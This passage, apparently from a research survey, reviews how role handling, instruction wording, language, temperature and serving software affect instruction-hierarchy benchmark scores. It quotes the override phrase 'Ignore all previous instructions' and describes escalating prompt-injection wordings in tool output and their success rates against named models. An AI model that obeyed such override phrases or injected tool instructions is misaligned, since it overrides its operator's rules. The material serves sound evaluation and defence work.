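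Another quick check is to send a message with an invented role name, such as "auditor". If the server returns an error, it validates roles. If it answers normally, it must be renaming the role, dropping the message or passing the unfamiliar name to the model. The booking code can rule out a dropped message.

The best way to detect a renamed role is to send the same conflicts twice, with the rule in the same position but labelled "system" in one run and "developer" in the other. If the provider converts one role into the other, the model receives identical prompts and the scores should differ only by chance. A reliable difference shows that the prompts, or the server's handling of them, differed. Similar scores are much weaker evidence that the provider converts the role, because distinct roles can also score alike, as two did for GPT-5 Mini on OpenAI's internal conflicts (0.84 and 0.83).

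The tester should therefore choose items on which the roles are known to matter. On TensorTrust, GPT-5 Mini's scores of 0.86 and 0.76 would be easy to tell apart with 500 independent items per role, because the standard error of the difference would be about 2.5 points. With 100 items per role, it would be about 5.5 points, and a real gap of 10 points could be mistaken for noise.

Comparing token probabilities is more sensitive than comparing replies, where the provider returns them. If the two labels produce the same prompt, the probabilities of the first reply token should match on every item, apart from small numerical differences between runs. Google's generateContent can return them. Jaya Shankar G S lists them among the features that o-series models on Azure don't support, so only replies can be compared there.

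A mapping can change after the tester has checked it. OpenAI's Chat Completions responses can include a `system_fingerprint`, a code that changes when OpenAI alters the configuration behind the model. The code doesn't show the role mapping, but a new value during a test is a good reason to repeat the checks before combining the results.

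## How the wording of the conflicting instructions changes the score

A tester could write the same test item as "Reply only with a JSON object" or "You must reply only with a JSON object, whatever the user says". These two wordings can produce very different scores, even when the rule reaches the model in the right role and position.

### Paraphrase, force and guidance

Testers make three kinds of change under the name of wording. For the JSON rule, they might look like this:

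| Change | System message | What differs from the original rule |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral paraphrase | "Give your whole reply as one JSON object." | Only the words |
| Force | "You must reply only with a JSON object. This is essential." | How strongly the operator insists |
| Guidance | "Reply only with a JSON object. If the user's message conflicts with this one, follow this one." | The model also gets a rule for settling the conflict |

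Paraphrasing the instructions is the only change that clearly leaves the test the same. Adding guidance about which instruction takes priority makes it partly a test of whether the model can apply a written priority rule, which ManyIH also tests. More forceful wording is harder to classify because it shows the model how much the operator cares about the rule.

Real prompts often combine forceful wording with a stated ranking, as in a system message that "takes absolute priority over any user input." Stricter wording can also change what an instruction requires. A translation followed by a comment satisfies "Translate this passage" but not "Output only the translation."

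Most hierarchy experiments on wording vary how forceful the instructions are and how much guidance they give. Few test neutral paraphrase, although any two testers writing the same item will word it differently by accident.

### Twenty-five combinations of wording

In the largest experiment of this kind, Balp-Straffon and colleagues wrote five versions each of the system message and the user message, and tested every combination.

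| System wording | What it adds to the rule | User wording | What it adds to the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | Nothing | Plain | Nothing |
| Compliance | The model must comply, whatever the user asks | Authority | The system instructions have been updated |
| Authority | The configuration is locked and outranks the user | Helpfulness | Following this would be most helpful |
| Persona | The rule is core to the assistant's identity | Jailbreak | Ignore all previous instructions |
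| Safety | Violations will be flagged for review | Pleading | This is really important to me |

Each of the 25 cells contains the benchmark's full set of 4,100 prompts.

The authority wording in the system message raised gpt-oss-20b's rate of following the system by 0.27 over the cell with bare and plain wording, but had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B. The jailbreak wording in the user message cut the rate for both Llama models to 0.02 or less, regardless of the system wording. Gemma-4-31B's rate stayed high in all 25 cells, and neither gpt-oss-20b nor Gemma-4-E4B collapsed as the Llama models did.

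The size of the Llama collapse depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or odds. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system instruction in only 10% of conflicts overall. If its rate was at most 2% in the jailbreak column, it must have averaged about 12% in the other four, so the jailbreak wording lowered the rate by only about 10 points. But a drop from 12% to 2% divides the odds of following the system instruction by nearly seven, while a 27-point rise from 50% would multiply them by a little over three. Percentage points understate changes near zero, so a comparison of models' sensitivity to wording should also give the starting rates.

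Balp-Straffon and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict whether a model would follow the system or the user, given only which conflict a prompt contained, which constraint came from which role, and which two wordings it used. Balanced accuracy was 80% for Llama-3.1-8B, 75% for Qwen2.5-7B and 77% for gpt-oss-20b, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of this accuracy comes from the constraints themselves, since models strongly prefer some of them.

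Two testers who each used a different cell of this grid could rank the same models differently. Suppose model A responds to the authority wording as gpt-oss-20b did, while model B's score doesn't change under that wording but falls sharply under the jailbreak wording, as the Llamas' scores did. The starting rates below and A's small loss in the last row are invented.

| Cell | Model A | Model B | Leader |
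|---|---|---|---|
| Bare system, plain user | 0.50 | 0.60 | B by 10 points |
| Authority system, plain user | 0.77 | 0.60 | A by 17 points |
| Bare system, jailbreak user | 0.45 | 0.02 | A by 43 points |

All three rows are results of a system-user conflict test. If a report left out the wording of the instructions, readers could not tell why the results differ.

The problem gets worse if each model is tested with its own wording. The System Authority Delta uses the bare cell. If the conflicts had used the authority wording, with the same control, gpt-oss-20b's delta would have risen from +0.20 to about +0.47, just above Gemma-4-31B's +0.45. A laboratory that wrote a careful system message for its own model but tested a competitor's model with the bare rule could reverse the two models' ranking without changing any weights.

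### Stricter rules and indirect requests

IH-Benchmark varies the wording within each scenario and publishes scores for each version. In its system-user conflicts, the rule has three levels of strictness. L1 states the rule directly. L2 strengthens it with clauses such as restrictions on encoding and an order to ignore attempts to override it. L3 also prescribes a specific refusal, and a reply passes only if it follows the rule and gives that refusal.

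McCauley and colleagues compared the levels on 99 scenarios that exist in all three versions. The table shows pass rates for some of their models.

| Model | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, medium reasoning | 98.4 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8 | 98.8 | 93.7 |
| GPT 5.2, medium reasoning | 85.2 | 93.3 | 100.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 73.8 | 96.0 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.1 | 88.6 | 41.1 |
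| Qwen 3 235B-A22B | 33.1 | 70.6 | 82.0 |
| Mean of 32 configurations | 78.3 | 93.2 | 85.0 |

Going from L1 to L2 raised the mean by 15 points and more than doubled Qwen's score. The added clauses combine force, guidance and a more exact demand, so the comparison can't show which of them helped.

Scoring explains at least part of the fall at L3. A model that keeps the rule but refuses in its own words fails at L3, although the same reply could have passed at L2. DeepSeek's 41.1% is therefore a lower limit on how often it kept the original rule, and the true figure could be as high as 100%. Scoring the rule and the refusal separately would show how often it kept the rule.

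DeepSeek leads Qwen by 37 points at L1 and trails it by 41 at L3. The L3 scores are more useful for choosing between the two for an application that needs a fixed refusal message, while L1 or L2 would better show which model ranks system instructions above user instructions.

The benchmark also varies the user's request. In P1 the user directly asks for what the rule forbids, such as saying a certain word. In P2 the user makes an ordinary request that could lead the model to break the rule, such as asking for a couple of examples when the forbidden word is "example". Across L1 and L2, models averaged 85.8% on P1 and 83.1% on P2. From P1 to P2, Grok 4.20 with reasoning fell from 96.3% to 86.3%, while Qwen 3 235B-A22B rose from 52.1% to 57.9%.

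P2 changes what the item tests as well as its phrasing. A model can satisfy both the system and user instructions by giving two examples without using the word "example", so it doesn't have to choose between them. The item instead tests whether the model detects that a rule applies to an innocent request. This matters to developers, but it isn't quite the same ability as choosing between conflicting instructions.

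The levels are defined differently for conflicts between the user and a tool. L1 gives no warning about tool output, L2 briefly tells the model to treat it as untrusted, and L3 explains prompt injection in detail. The levels therefore differ almost only in how much guidance they give. Mean scores rose from 63.4% at L1 to 69.3% at L2 and 76.2% at L3, but the benefit varied widely between models. Grok 4.20 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had similar scores at L1 (31.0% and 31.6%), but at L3 Grok reached 88.9% and Nova only 35.2%. Grok also went from 30 points behind GLM 5 at L1 to 5 points ahead at L3.

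The attacker's wording matters as well. McCauley and colleagues presented the hostile instruction in four ways, each building on the last:

1. appended to the tool's output as plain text, on which models averaged 75.4%
2. with formatting that makes it look separate from the data, 69.6%
3. with an acknowledgement of the genuine content first, 69.6%
4. with an explicit request to pause the original task, 64.0%

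Nova 2 Lite's score fell from 46.2% on the plain version to 12.4% on the last. Grok 4.20's score rose from 50.6% to 77.2%, perhaps because a more elaborate attack is easier to recognize. The attacker's wording mattered less when models were given a warning. The gap between the first and last versions shrank from 14.8 points without a warning to 7.9 with the detailed one.

### When both sides insist

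IHEval includes weak and strict versions of both conflicting instructions, so it can measure how the forcefulness of each affects the score. The strict version requires the model to do nothing else. The table shows average scores on three tasks in which the system message sets one job and the user asks for another.

| Task | Both weak | Only system strict | Only user strict | Both strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
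| Extraction | 31.8 | 37.1 | 9.3 | 16.3 |
| Generation | 28.3 | 50.6 | 10.4 | 24.5 |
| Classification | 25.9 | 47.0 | 21.5 | 38.8 |

On the generation task, the score ranges from 10.4 to 50.6 depending on which instruction is worded more strictly. The wording matters much less when both instructions are equally strict. Averaged over the three tasks, the score is 28.7 when both are weak and 26.5 when both are strict. A benchmark with emphatic system messages and casual user requests would therefore make every model look better than a benchmark with the reverse.

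The weak versions also allow replies that follow both instructions. A model told to extract verbs and then asked for a translation could give one after the other. Zhang and colleagues found that 9% of the failures on these tasks were replies of this kind. Making either instruction strict rules out such replies, so some of the difference between the columns comes from what the instructions require rather than their tone.

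The same researchers tried guidance alone, adding a paragraph at the start of the system message that gave the full ranking from system to tool output. It helped far less than the warnings in IH-Benchmark. LLaMA-3.1-70B's average rose from 14.0 to 17.1, while GPT-4o's score fell from 71.7 to 65.7 on these tasks and from 63.2 to 56.0 on tool use. This might be because the models were older, or because the paragraph was general while IH-Benchmark's warnings named the threat.

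### Longer rules and claims of rank

*Control Illusion* tests something close to a neutral paraphrase. Geng and colleagues used a language model to expand the constraints from an average of 10 words to 89, and the tasks from 15 to 120. One researcher checked that the meaning had not changed. They also ran both the short and long versions with an added sentence telling the model that it must always follow the constraint. The table gives the share of all replies that satisfied only the system's constraint.

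| Model | Short | Short, emphasized | Long | Long, emphasized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.0 | 63.8 | 35.8 | 40.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.7 | 49.4 | 41.8 | 43.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.3 | 32.6 | 41.0 | 47.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.2 | 31.7 | 17.8 | 25.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1 | 11.8 | 8.9 | 8.7 |

These models are old, but the table clearly shows that wording can change how models rank. Claude is 27 points behind GPT-4o on short constraints and 7 ahead on long, emphasized ones. Longer prompts made all the models slightly worse at following a single constraint, by 5 points for both GPT-4o and Claude, so a general loss of ability can't explain why one model's score fell and the other's rose. The longer versions are imperfect paraphrases, because they add reasons and detail in support of each constraint, and a model that responds to reasons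 could benefit from them.

In another experiment, Geng and colleagues put both constraints in one user message and described one as having more authority than the other. They attributed the constraints to a CEO and an intern, or to the journal *Nature* and a personal blog, or they wrote that 90% of experts supported one and a minority supported the other.

| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
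|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 47.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.3 | 26.6 | 27.6 | 53.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.7 | 56.2 | 57.6 | 61.5 |

The table is weaker evidence than it seems for the researchers' conclusion that social authority sways models more than the system role does. The experiment balanced the order of the constraints and which of them had the higher rank, so a model that ignored the claims would follow the higher-ranked constraint as often as the lower-ranked one, up to 50% of the time each. Qwen's 34.2% might reflect deference to the CEO, or Qwen might follow one constraint at random in 68% of replies and neither in the rest. Only rates above 50% prove that the higher rank won more often.

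By this standard, GPT-4o mini clearly deferred to all three kinds of authority. Claude's 53.2% is an average of 75.6% with the constraints in one order and 30.8% in the other, so position influenced it at least as much as the majority did. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* repeated the experiment on other models and found that Llama-3.1-70B without steering followed the CEO in 42.5% of short prompts and 60.8% of long ones, so even the evidence for social authority depends on the length of the wording.

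*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to separate credentials from commands. When models worked with a partner described as qualified and experienced, the difference in status produced only a 6% asymmetry, which could be chance. When the prompt named a junior and a senior and stated whose judgment took precedence, the asymmetry between copies of the same model was 35%. In the terms of the table at the start of this section, the credentials added force and the second prompt added guidance, and only the guidance had a clear effect.

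### The language of each instruction

Translation changes every word of an instruction while keeping its demand and its source, so it comes nearer to neutral paraphrase than most of the changes above. Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026), in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*, built a benchmark called XIH-Bench, which writes each side of a conflict in English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi or Chinese. It covers formatting, translation tasks, password defence and personas, in 78,894 test items. The score is

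HCR = (score with the conflict) / (score without the conflict),

so a model that gets 80% without a conflict and 40% with one has an HCR of 50%. Dividing in this way stops a model's general weakness in a language from counting as a failure to rank instructions.

Averaged over 13 models, system-user conflicts gave these results:

| System message | User message | HCR |
|---|---|---|
| English | Hindi | 52.4% |
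| English | English | 45.9% |
| Hindi | Hindi | 42.1% |
| Hindi | English | 41.0% |

Models were generally more likely to follow an instruction written in English, whether it came from the system message or the user. Some models favoured another language. Qwen3-30B's HCR was 25% with the higher-ranked instruction in Chinese and 20 to 21% with it in any of the other languages tested. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, switching the higher-ranked instruction from English to another language lowered HCR by at least 11 points.

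Twelve of the 13 models scored higher when the conflicting instructions were in different languages than when they were in the same language, by an average of 3 points. Moon and colleagues suggest that a change of language helps a model distinguish the two instructions, as a stronger role marker might, though they didn't test this directly.

The formula corrects for how well a model follows the higher-ranked instruction, but not for how well it understands the lower-ranked one. If a model reads Hindi poorly, a user's Hindi request is easy to override because the model barely understands it, so the HCR rises even though the model is no better at prioritizing higher-ranked instructions. Running the lower-ranked instruction alone would show whether the model can follow it.

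### Newer models and stricter checkers

Research on prompt sensitivity predates these benchmarks. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2024) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as separators and spacing, and found that LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy varied by up to 76 points. That model dates from 2023, and the test prompts contained worked examples but no conflicting instructions, so the figure doesn't predict how much a hierarchy score would vary.

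Wording changes the scores of the strongest models in the more recent benchmarks much less. GPT 5.4 stayed between 98.4% and 100% at all three levels of strictness in system-user conflicts, and GPT-5's HCR varied by only 2.3 points with the language of the higher-ranked instruction. But scores near 100% can't reveal a model's sensitivity to wording, and harder items might bring the differences back. Claude Opus 4.6, which never failed a tool conflict under any wording, scored 95.5% on direct user requests and 89.2% on indirect ones.

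Some of the apparent sensitivity to wording comes from how replies are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on the same benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They traced much of the variation in scores to rigid answer matching and to scoring by token probabilities, which miss correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. The variation shrank substantially when another language model judged the replies.

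Automatic checkers are especially likely to misjudge replies in conflict tests, because a forceful instruction can change how a model talks about the conflict as well as which side it takes. A reply might open with "I can't use numbered lists" and then give bullets, or quote the forbidden word while explaining that it won't use it. Balp-Straffon and colleagues audited their 41 checkers on conflict replies and had to change 19, partly to handle quoted words and opening refusals. Their present-tense checker still looked mainly for past-tense verbs to rule out, so it passed a future-tense reply when they altered a model's activations to make it follow the system instruction.

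To tell whether differences in score come from the model or the checker, a tester can have people label a sample of replies from each wording without knowing which wording produced them. If the labels agree with the checker equally well for all wordings, the differences come from the model.

### Whether a model should be indifferent to wording

Zhang and colleagues argue that a model should follow instructions according to their rank, regardless of tone. On this view, any effect of wording is a defect, and the Llama models' response to "Ignore all previous instructions" is a severe one.

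An operator's phrasing is often the only clue to whether a rule is firm or a default that users may override. "Answer in English" may just describe what the operator expects most users to want, while "Answer only in English, even if the user asks for another language" is clearly a firm rule. A model that followed the second instruction more strictly than the first would be interpreting the operator correctly, and this could explain part of gpt-oss-20b's gain of 0.27.

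In a sound instruction hierarchy, the model may follow the system instruction more often as that instruction becomes more explicit. A user who writes "Ignore all previous instructions" wants to cancel the operator's rule but has no authority to do so. So once the system instruction rules out exceptions, the model should follow it at the same rate however the user words the conflicting request.

The Llama models fail this test, because the jailbreak wording overcame even the system message that required compliance whatever the user asked. The older models in IHEval fail it too. When the system message was strict, making the user's instruction strict as well cut the generation score from 50.6 to 24.5, although the user's rank had not changed.

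The correct behaviour is less certain with a bare rule. The operator may have meant it as a default, in which case a user's plea for an exception is relevant and some movement along the row is reasonable. Bare rules are common in benchmarks because they are simple and treat every model alike, but they also make a low score easiest to excuse. Explicit rules remove that excuse but give the model part of the answer. A benchmark that includes both can show whether a model has learned the ranking or needs the operator to spell it out.

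## Temperature, random seeds and serving software

A tester can send a model the same prompt twice and get a JSON object the first time and a plain sentence the second. Most of this variation comes from the random draw that picks each token, and the temperature controls how random that draw is. Some of it comes from the server's arithmetic and remains even without a random draw.

### How temperature acts on a conflict

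At each step, the model gives every possible next token a score. If token i has the score zᵢ and the temperature is T, the probability of drawing that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

The softmax formula divides each token's score by the temperature, T, before converting the scores to probabilities. A small T widens the gaps between scores, so the top token gets nearly all the probability, while a large T narrows them. Dividing by zero is impossible, so software uses greedy decoding at a temperature of 0, which means it always takes the top token.

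Suppose the JSON item has only two plausible openings: a brace, which starts the object the system message demands, and the word "The", which starts the sentence the user wants. Let d be the brace's score minus the score of "The". The probability of following the system message is then

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T)).

Greedy decoding follows the system every time, whether the opening that obeys it is ahead by d = 0.5 or d = 3. Sampling at temperature 1 follows the system in 62% of replies when d is 0.5 and in 95% when d is 3. Greedy scores therefore depend only on which opening is ahead, while sampled scores also depend on how far ahead it is.

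This difference can reverse a ranking of two models. Suppose model A favours the system by 0.5 on 60% of items and the user by 3 on the rest. Model B favours the system by 3 on 55% of items and the user by 0.5 on the rest.

| Temperature | Model A's hierarchy score | Model B's hierarchy score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 60% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 58% |
| 0.6 | 42% | 68% |
| 1.0 | 39% | 69% |

At temperature 1, model A scores 0.6 × 0.622 + 0.4 × 0.047 = 0.39, and model B scores 0.55 × 0.953 + 0.45 × 0.378 = 0.69. Model B overtakes model A as the temperature rises past about 0.17. These numbers are hypothetical, and the reversal depends on model A winning narrowly and losing heavily. If all the gaps were the same size, a higher temperature would pull both scores towards 50% without changing which was higher.

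Real replies are also more varied than this. A model can open with a sentence and still give the object afterwards. With a reasoning model, whether it gives the object may be determined hundreds of tokens before it writes the brace.

Three other settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and min-p drops any token that is much less likely than the top one. With a top-p of 0.8, an opening token with a probability of 0.85 becomes certain, so the model never fails an item that it would otherwise fail in 15% of draws. Two testers who both report a temperature of 0.7 can therefore get different scores if these other settings differ.

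The choice among these settings matters most at high temperatures. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) ran Qwen3.5-9B as a coding agent on 100 software issues. At temperature 1, the agent resolved 33 to 37% of them under every rule. At 1.5, it resolved 50% with min-p, 1% with top-p and none without a rule. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports a similar collapse in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, which produced a final answer line at temperature 2 only with a top-k limit. Replies this degraded would follow neither instruction in a conflict test, so the score would fall even if the model's priorities had not changed.

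### Flips in tests of refusal

The most detailed temperature experiment on a related behaviour measured refusals. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests, at four temperatures and with five random seeds. The study first appeared in December 2025, and the figures below come from its October 2026 revision. Each prompt contained a single request and no system message, so the results are evidence about refusal, not instruction hierarchy.

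Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the flip rate, the percentage of requests whose five replies did not all get the same label.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.0 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 18.6 |
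| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 |

Temperature changed which models looked stable. Llama had nearly the lowest flip rate at temperature 0 and the highest at 1. The Qwen 3 column is harder to interpret because that model's default template normally leaves thinking on, and Larsen's cap of 512 tokens per reply may have cut off many replies mid-reasoning.

Larsen also calculates a stability index for each request. If n_c of its N replies have label c, then

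stability = max(n_c) / N.

A request with 12 refusals, 5 partial answers and 3 full ones has an index of 0.6. The average index over all requests and models fell only from 0.977 at temperature 0 to 0.942 at temperature 1, because most requests got the same label every time. Labels varied mainly for a few kinds of request. On Llama, the 112 requests for copyrighted text averaged 0.568, while requests about self-harm averaged 0.990. In the formula above, the copyright requests probably have small score gaps.

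Flip rates are comparable only between tests with the same number of replies per request. A request that gets its usual label 95% of the time has a 23% chance of flipping in five replies and a 64% chance in twenty. Larsen's overall range of 18 to 28% is based on all 20 replies to each request, so it can't be compared with the figures in the table.

The judge caused some of the flips. At temperature 0, Qwen2.5 gave five identical replies to 154 of the requests, but the judge labeled the replies inconsistently for 9 of them. The judge therefore caused at least 9 of the model's 81 flips at that temperature. The real number could be much higher, since the same rate of inconsistency across all 876 requests would produce about 50 flips even if the replies to each request were identical. Llama gave five identical replies to 643 requests, and the judge labeled the replies inconsistently for only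 1 of them.

Larsen's judge ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed to the noise in its grades. Conflict tests graded by code, such as a program that parses JSON, avoid this noise. IH-Benchmark's language-model judge also ran at its default temperature, but it agreed with human labels on all 300 replies in a validation sample, so it may be less noisy than Larsen's.

A high flip rate can leave the average score unchanged, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. In Larsen's experiment, flips were generally most common at temperature 1, and full compliance was lowest there, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that less coherent replies may explain the low compliance.

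### Repeated runs of hierarchy tests

Hierarchy benchmarks tend to use the same sampling settings throughout. IHEval, IH-Benchmark and WhoWins never varied the temperature alone, so they can't show whether real conflict items behave as in the example of models A and B. The repeated runs do show how much scores vary when no setting changes.

Over the five runs of IH-Benchmark by McCauley and colleagues, the standard deviation of the overall score ranged from 0.1 points for GPT 5.4 to 2.5 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Scores for single categories varied much more. GLM 4.7 Flash averaged 53.0% on system-user conflicts about disclosing information, with a standard deviation of 10.9 points, partly because that category has only 35 scenarios.

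Independent sampling may not explain all of Kimi's variation between runs. Its average on user-tool conflicts had a standard deviation of 3.3 points. Based on the standard deviations of the six categories in that average, it would have been about 1.8 if the categories had varied independently. They therefore seem to have risen and fallen together, as they would if the service or the format of the model's replies was worse in some runs than in others. Five runs are too few to be sure.

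*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) compared repeated runs of the same task, using agents that read hostile instructions in tool output. For three model families, two runs had the same outcome in 90 to 99% of cases without thinking, but only 65 to 94% with thinking. The overall attack success rate was steadier, with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 3.4 points between runs. Even so, thinking lowered that rate by 4.6 points on one group of tasks, and a comparison of single runs would have shown the opposite effect 14% of the time.

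This ordinary disagreement between runs can be mistaken for the effect of another setting. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) sent GPT-5-mini pairs of equivalent prompts, and the answers agreed in 67.1% of cases. When it sent the original prompt twice, the answers agreed in only 75.1% of cases. The change of prompt therefore accounts for at most about 8 points of the 32.9% disagreement. The experiments on wording and templates also need a baseline from repeated identical prompts whenever they count flips.

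Evidence from related tasks suggests that temperature often has little effect on average scores. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures 0 and 1 on 1,094 factual recall questions, holding everything else fixed. The rate of complete recall changed by less than half a point in all four models, and their ranking stayed the same. In *ToolFailBench* (2026), a test of tool use, QwQ-32B scored 75.47% at temperature 0 and 75.60% with sampling, although sampling reduced the number of runs stuck in repetition from 34 to 22 in 1,000.

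*Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (2026) reports an apparent exception, but the evidence is weak. Under one protocol, Gemini adopted contaminated answers in 23.5% of cases at temperature 0 and in none at 0.3 or 0.7. The results at 0.3 and 0.7 come from only six observations each, and a true rate of 23.5% would give zero in six about 20% of the time.

Factual recall may also be a poor guide to conflicts. A conflict item has two acceptable ways to begin the reply, so small score gaps could be more common than on a question with one right answer. Running the same conflicts on several models at three or four temperatures, with enough draws per item to estimate each rate, would settle this. For open-weight models, a first step that takes less compute is to record the scores of the competing openings once and use the formula to calculate the expected choice at every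 temperature. This works only on items where the first token decides the reply.

### Why temperature 0 does not always repeat

Greedy decoding often gives different replies to the same prompt, even though it involves no random draw. This happens because the model's scores for possible next tokens can change slightly from one request to the next.

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. In a common 16-bit number format, 2048 + 1 rounds to 2048, and adding another 1 gives 2048 again. Adding the two ones first gives 2, and 2048 + 2 gives 2050. A model's scores come from very long sums like this, which a graphics processor (GPU) splits into parts and adds in parallel.

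The way it splits them can depend on the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together, so other people's requests may change the last digits of a tester's scores. This rarely matters when one token is well ahead. When the brace and "The" are almost tied, a tiny change can reverse their order, and greedy decoding then produces a completely different reply. Sampling at temperature 1 is less sensitive to such changes because they barely alter the probabilities.

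*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (Suzuki, 2026) measured these effects on a task where the model reads a document and labels a requirement as satisfied, not satisfied or impossible to determine. Suzuki ran Gemma 4 31B on one GPU using vLLM. This software has an optional batch-invariant mode that makes the result independent of how the server groups requests. The table shows what changed when several requests arrived at once.

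| Server setting | Requests at once | Prompts with any change in output | Prompts with a changed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant mode on | 8 | 0 of 70 | 0 of 70 |
| Batch-invariant mode off | 8 | 58 of 70 | 5 of 70 |
| Mode on, prompts processed in smaller chunks | 8 | 114 and 122 of 776, in two runs | 6 and 8 of 776 |
| Mode on, prompts processed in smaller chunks | 16 | 167 of 776 | 8 of 776 |

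The batch-invariant mode made the run 18% slower. It also no longer guaranteed repeatable output once Suzuki lowered the number of prompt tokens that the server processes in one step, although requests sent one at a time still gave the original output. Qwen3.8-27B could not run in this mode.

The type of GPU had a larger effect on the labels. Switching from the original RTX PRO 6000 to an H100 changed 30 of the 650 labels with unchanged prompts (4.6%). A second H100 produced the same labels as the first, so this was a fixed difference between the two kinds of hardware, and more draws on one machine would not average it out. Changing 4.6% of the labels does not necessarily change a score by 4.6 points, because some changes would raise the score and others would lower it.

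The number format can cause a similar fixed difference. Running a model in fewer bits rounds its weights or intermediate results more coarsely, which shifts the scores even if every run repeats perfectly. McCauley and colleagues tested Gemma 4 in NVFP4, a four-bit format, so their results may not match a test of the same model in 16 bits. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Qwen 3 ran in one 16-bit format on an older version of vLLM, and Qwen 3.5 ran in another on a newer version, so the difference between the two families could be partly due to the software. Neither study ran the same model in two formats to measure the effect of the format.

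Mixture-of-experts models add another source of variation because a router sends each token through only a few of the model's many subnetworks, called experts. If two experts are nearly tied, a rounding difference can send the token through a different one, which may change the scores much more than rounding alone. Some serving software also limits how many tokens an expert accepts, so other requests in the batch can affect a token's route. Suzuki's tests don't isolate the effect of routing, so its size in conflict tests remains unclear.

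Customers of hosted models see these effects combined. Suzuki tested seven models through two commercial services each, sending 70 prompts to all 14 deployments five times a day for two days. In 12 of the 14, the label changed for at least one prompt. Most of those 12 sampled at temperatures that the customer couldn't set to 0, but Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature 0 without reasoning. Through Anthropic's own API, its full output varied on 31 prompts and its label on 4. Through Amazon Bedrock, its full output varied on 2 prompts and its label on none.

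Testing on only one day can miss some of the variation. On each day, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label in all five runs of every prompt, but one or two labels, depending on the service, differed between the days even though the model's name had not changed.

### What a random seed fixes

A random seed sets the sequence of random numbers the sampler uses. With the same seed and exactly the same token scores, the software draws the same tokens. This helps someone repeat a run, but it doesn't make the run more representative. A benchmark score from seed 42 is based on one sampled response per item, and rerunning with seed 42 doesn't show how much the score varies across seeds.

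*Position, Role or Label?* makes three draws per trial and derives a separate seed for each from the run, the trial and the repeat number. The draws differ, and a tester can request each one again by reusing its seed, although another server may return different tokens.

Hosted models offer less control. *ToolFailBench* set a seed wherever the provider accepted one, but Anthropic's API did not, so the benchmark relied on temperature 0 to make the Claude runs deterministic. Suzuki's results for Claude Haiku 4.5 show that temperature 0 doesn't guarantee deterministic output.

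A reported seed may also be unrelated to the model's sampling. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) used a fixed seed for each simulated participant to control the stimuli and their order, but the models sampled without a seed. If a hierarchy benchmark shuffles its items, a reported seed could likewise refer to either the shuffling or the sampling.

### Settings that belong to a model or its API

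Developers often recommend sampling values, which can differ between modes of the same model. *Position, Role or Label?* followed the Qwen 3 recommendations of temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.8 with thinking off, and temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 with thinking on. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) ran Qwen3.8-27B at temperature 0 with thinking off and at the recommended 0.6 with thinking on. In both studies, the two modes therefore differ in sampling as well as reasoning.

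One model can also have several recommended settings, so "we used the recommended settings" does not fully describe a test. The Qwen3.5 model card recommends a temperature of 1.0 for general tasks with thinking and 0.6 for precise coding. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) planned to use 1.0 for its small Qwen3.5 model but switched to 0.6 to match the experiment it was replicating.

That replication also used a presence penalty of 1.5, which lowers the score of every token that has already appeared in the reply. At temperature 1, this divides a token's odds by about 4.5. The penalty could distort the JSON item, because a JSON object, unlike a plain sentence, needs the same quotation marks repeatedly. *Position, Role or Label?* set the penalty to 0 for this reason.

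Whether and how much a model reasons can affect scores far more than these values do. The table gives overall IH-Benchmark scores from McCauley and colleagues for models they ran at more than one reasoning setting.

| Model | Lower setting | Higher setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 87.6 (none) | 97.8 (medium) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.0 (off) | 94.3 (on) |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.4 (off) | 76.9 (on) |
| GPT 5 Nano | 58.9 (low) | 68.0 (medium) |

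Reasoning raised all four averages, but not every score within them. In Grok's user-tool conflicts, the score for keeping to the required format rose from 3.6% to 52.8%, while the score for protecting information fell from 87.9% to 46.7%. Each run used the provider's default sampling, which might also differ between modes.

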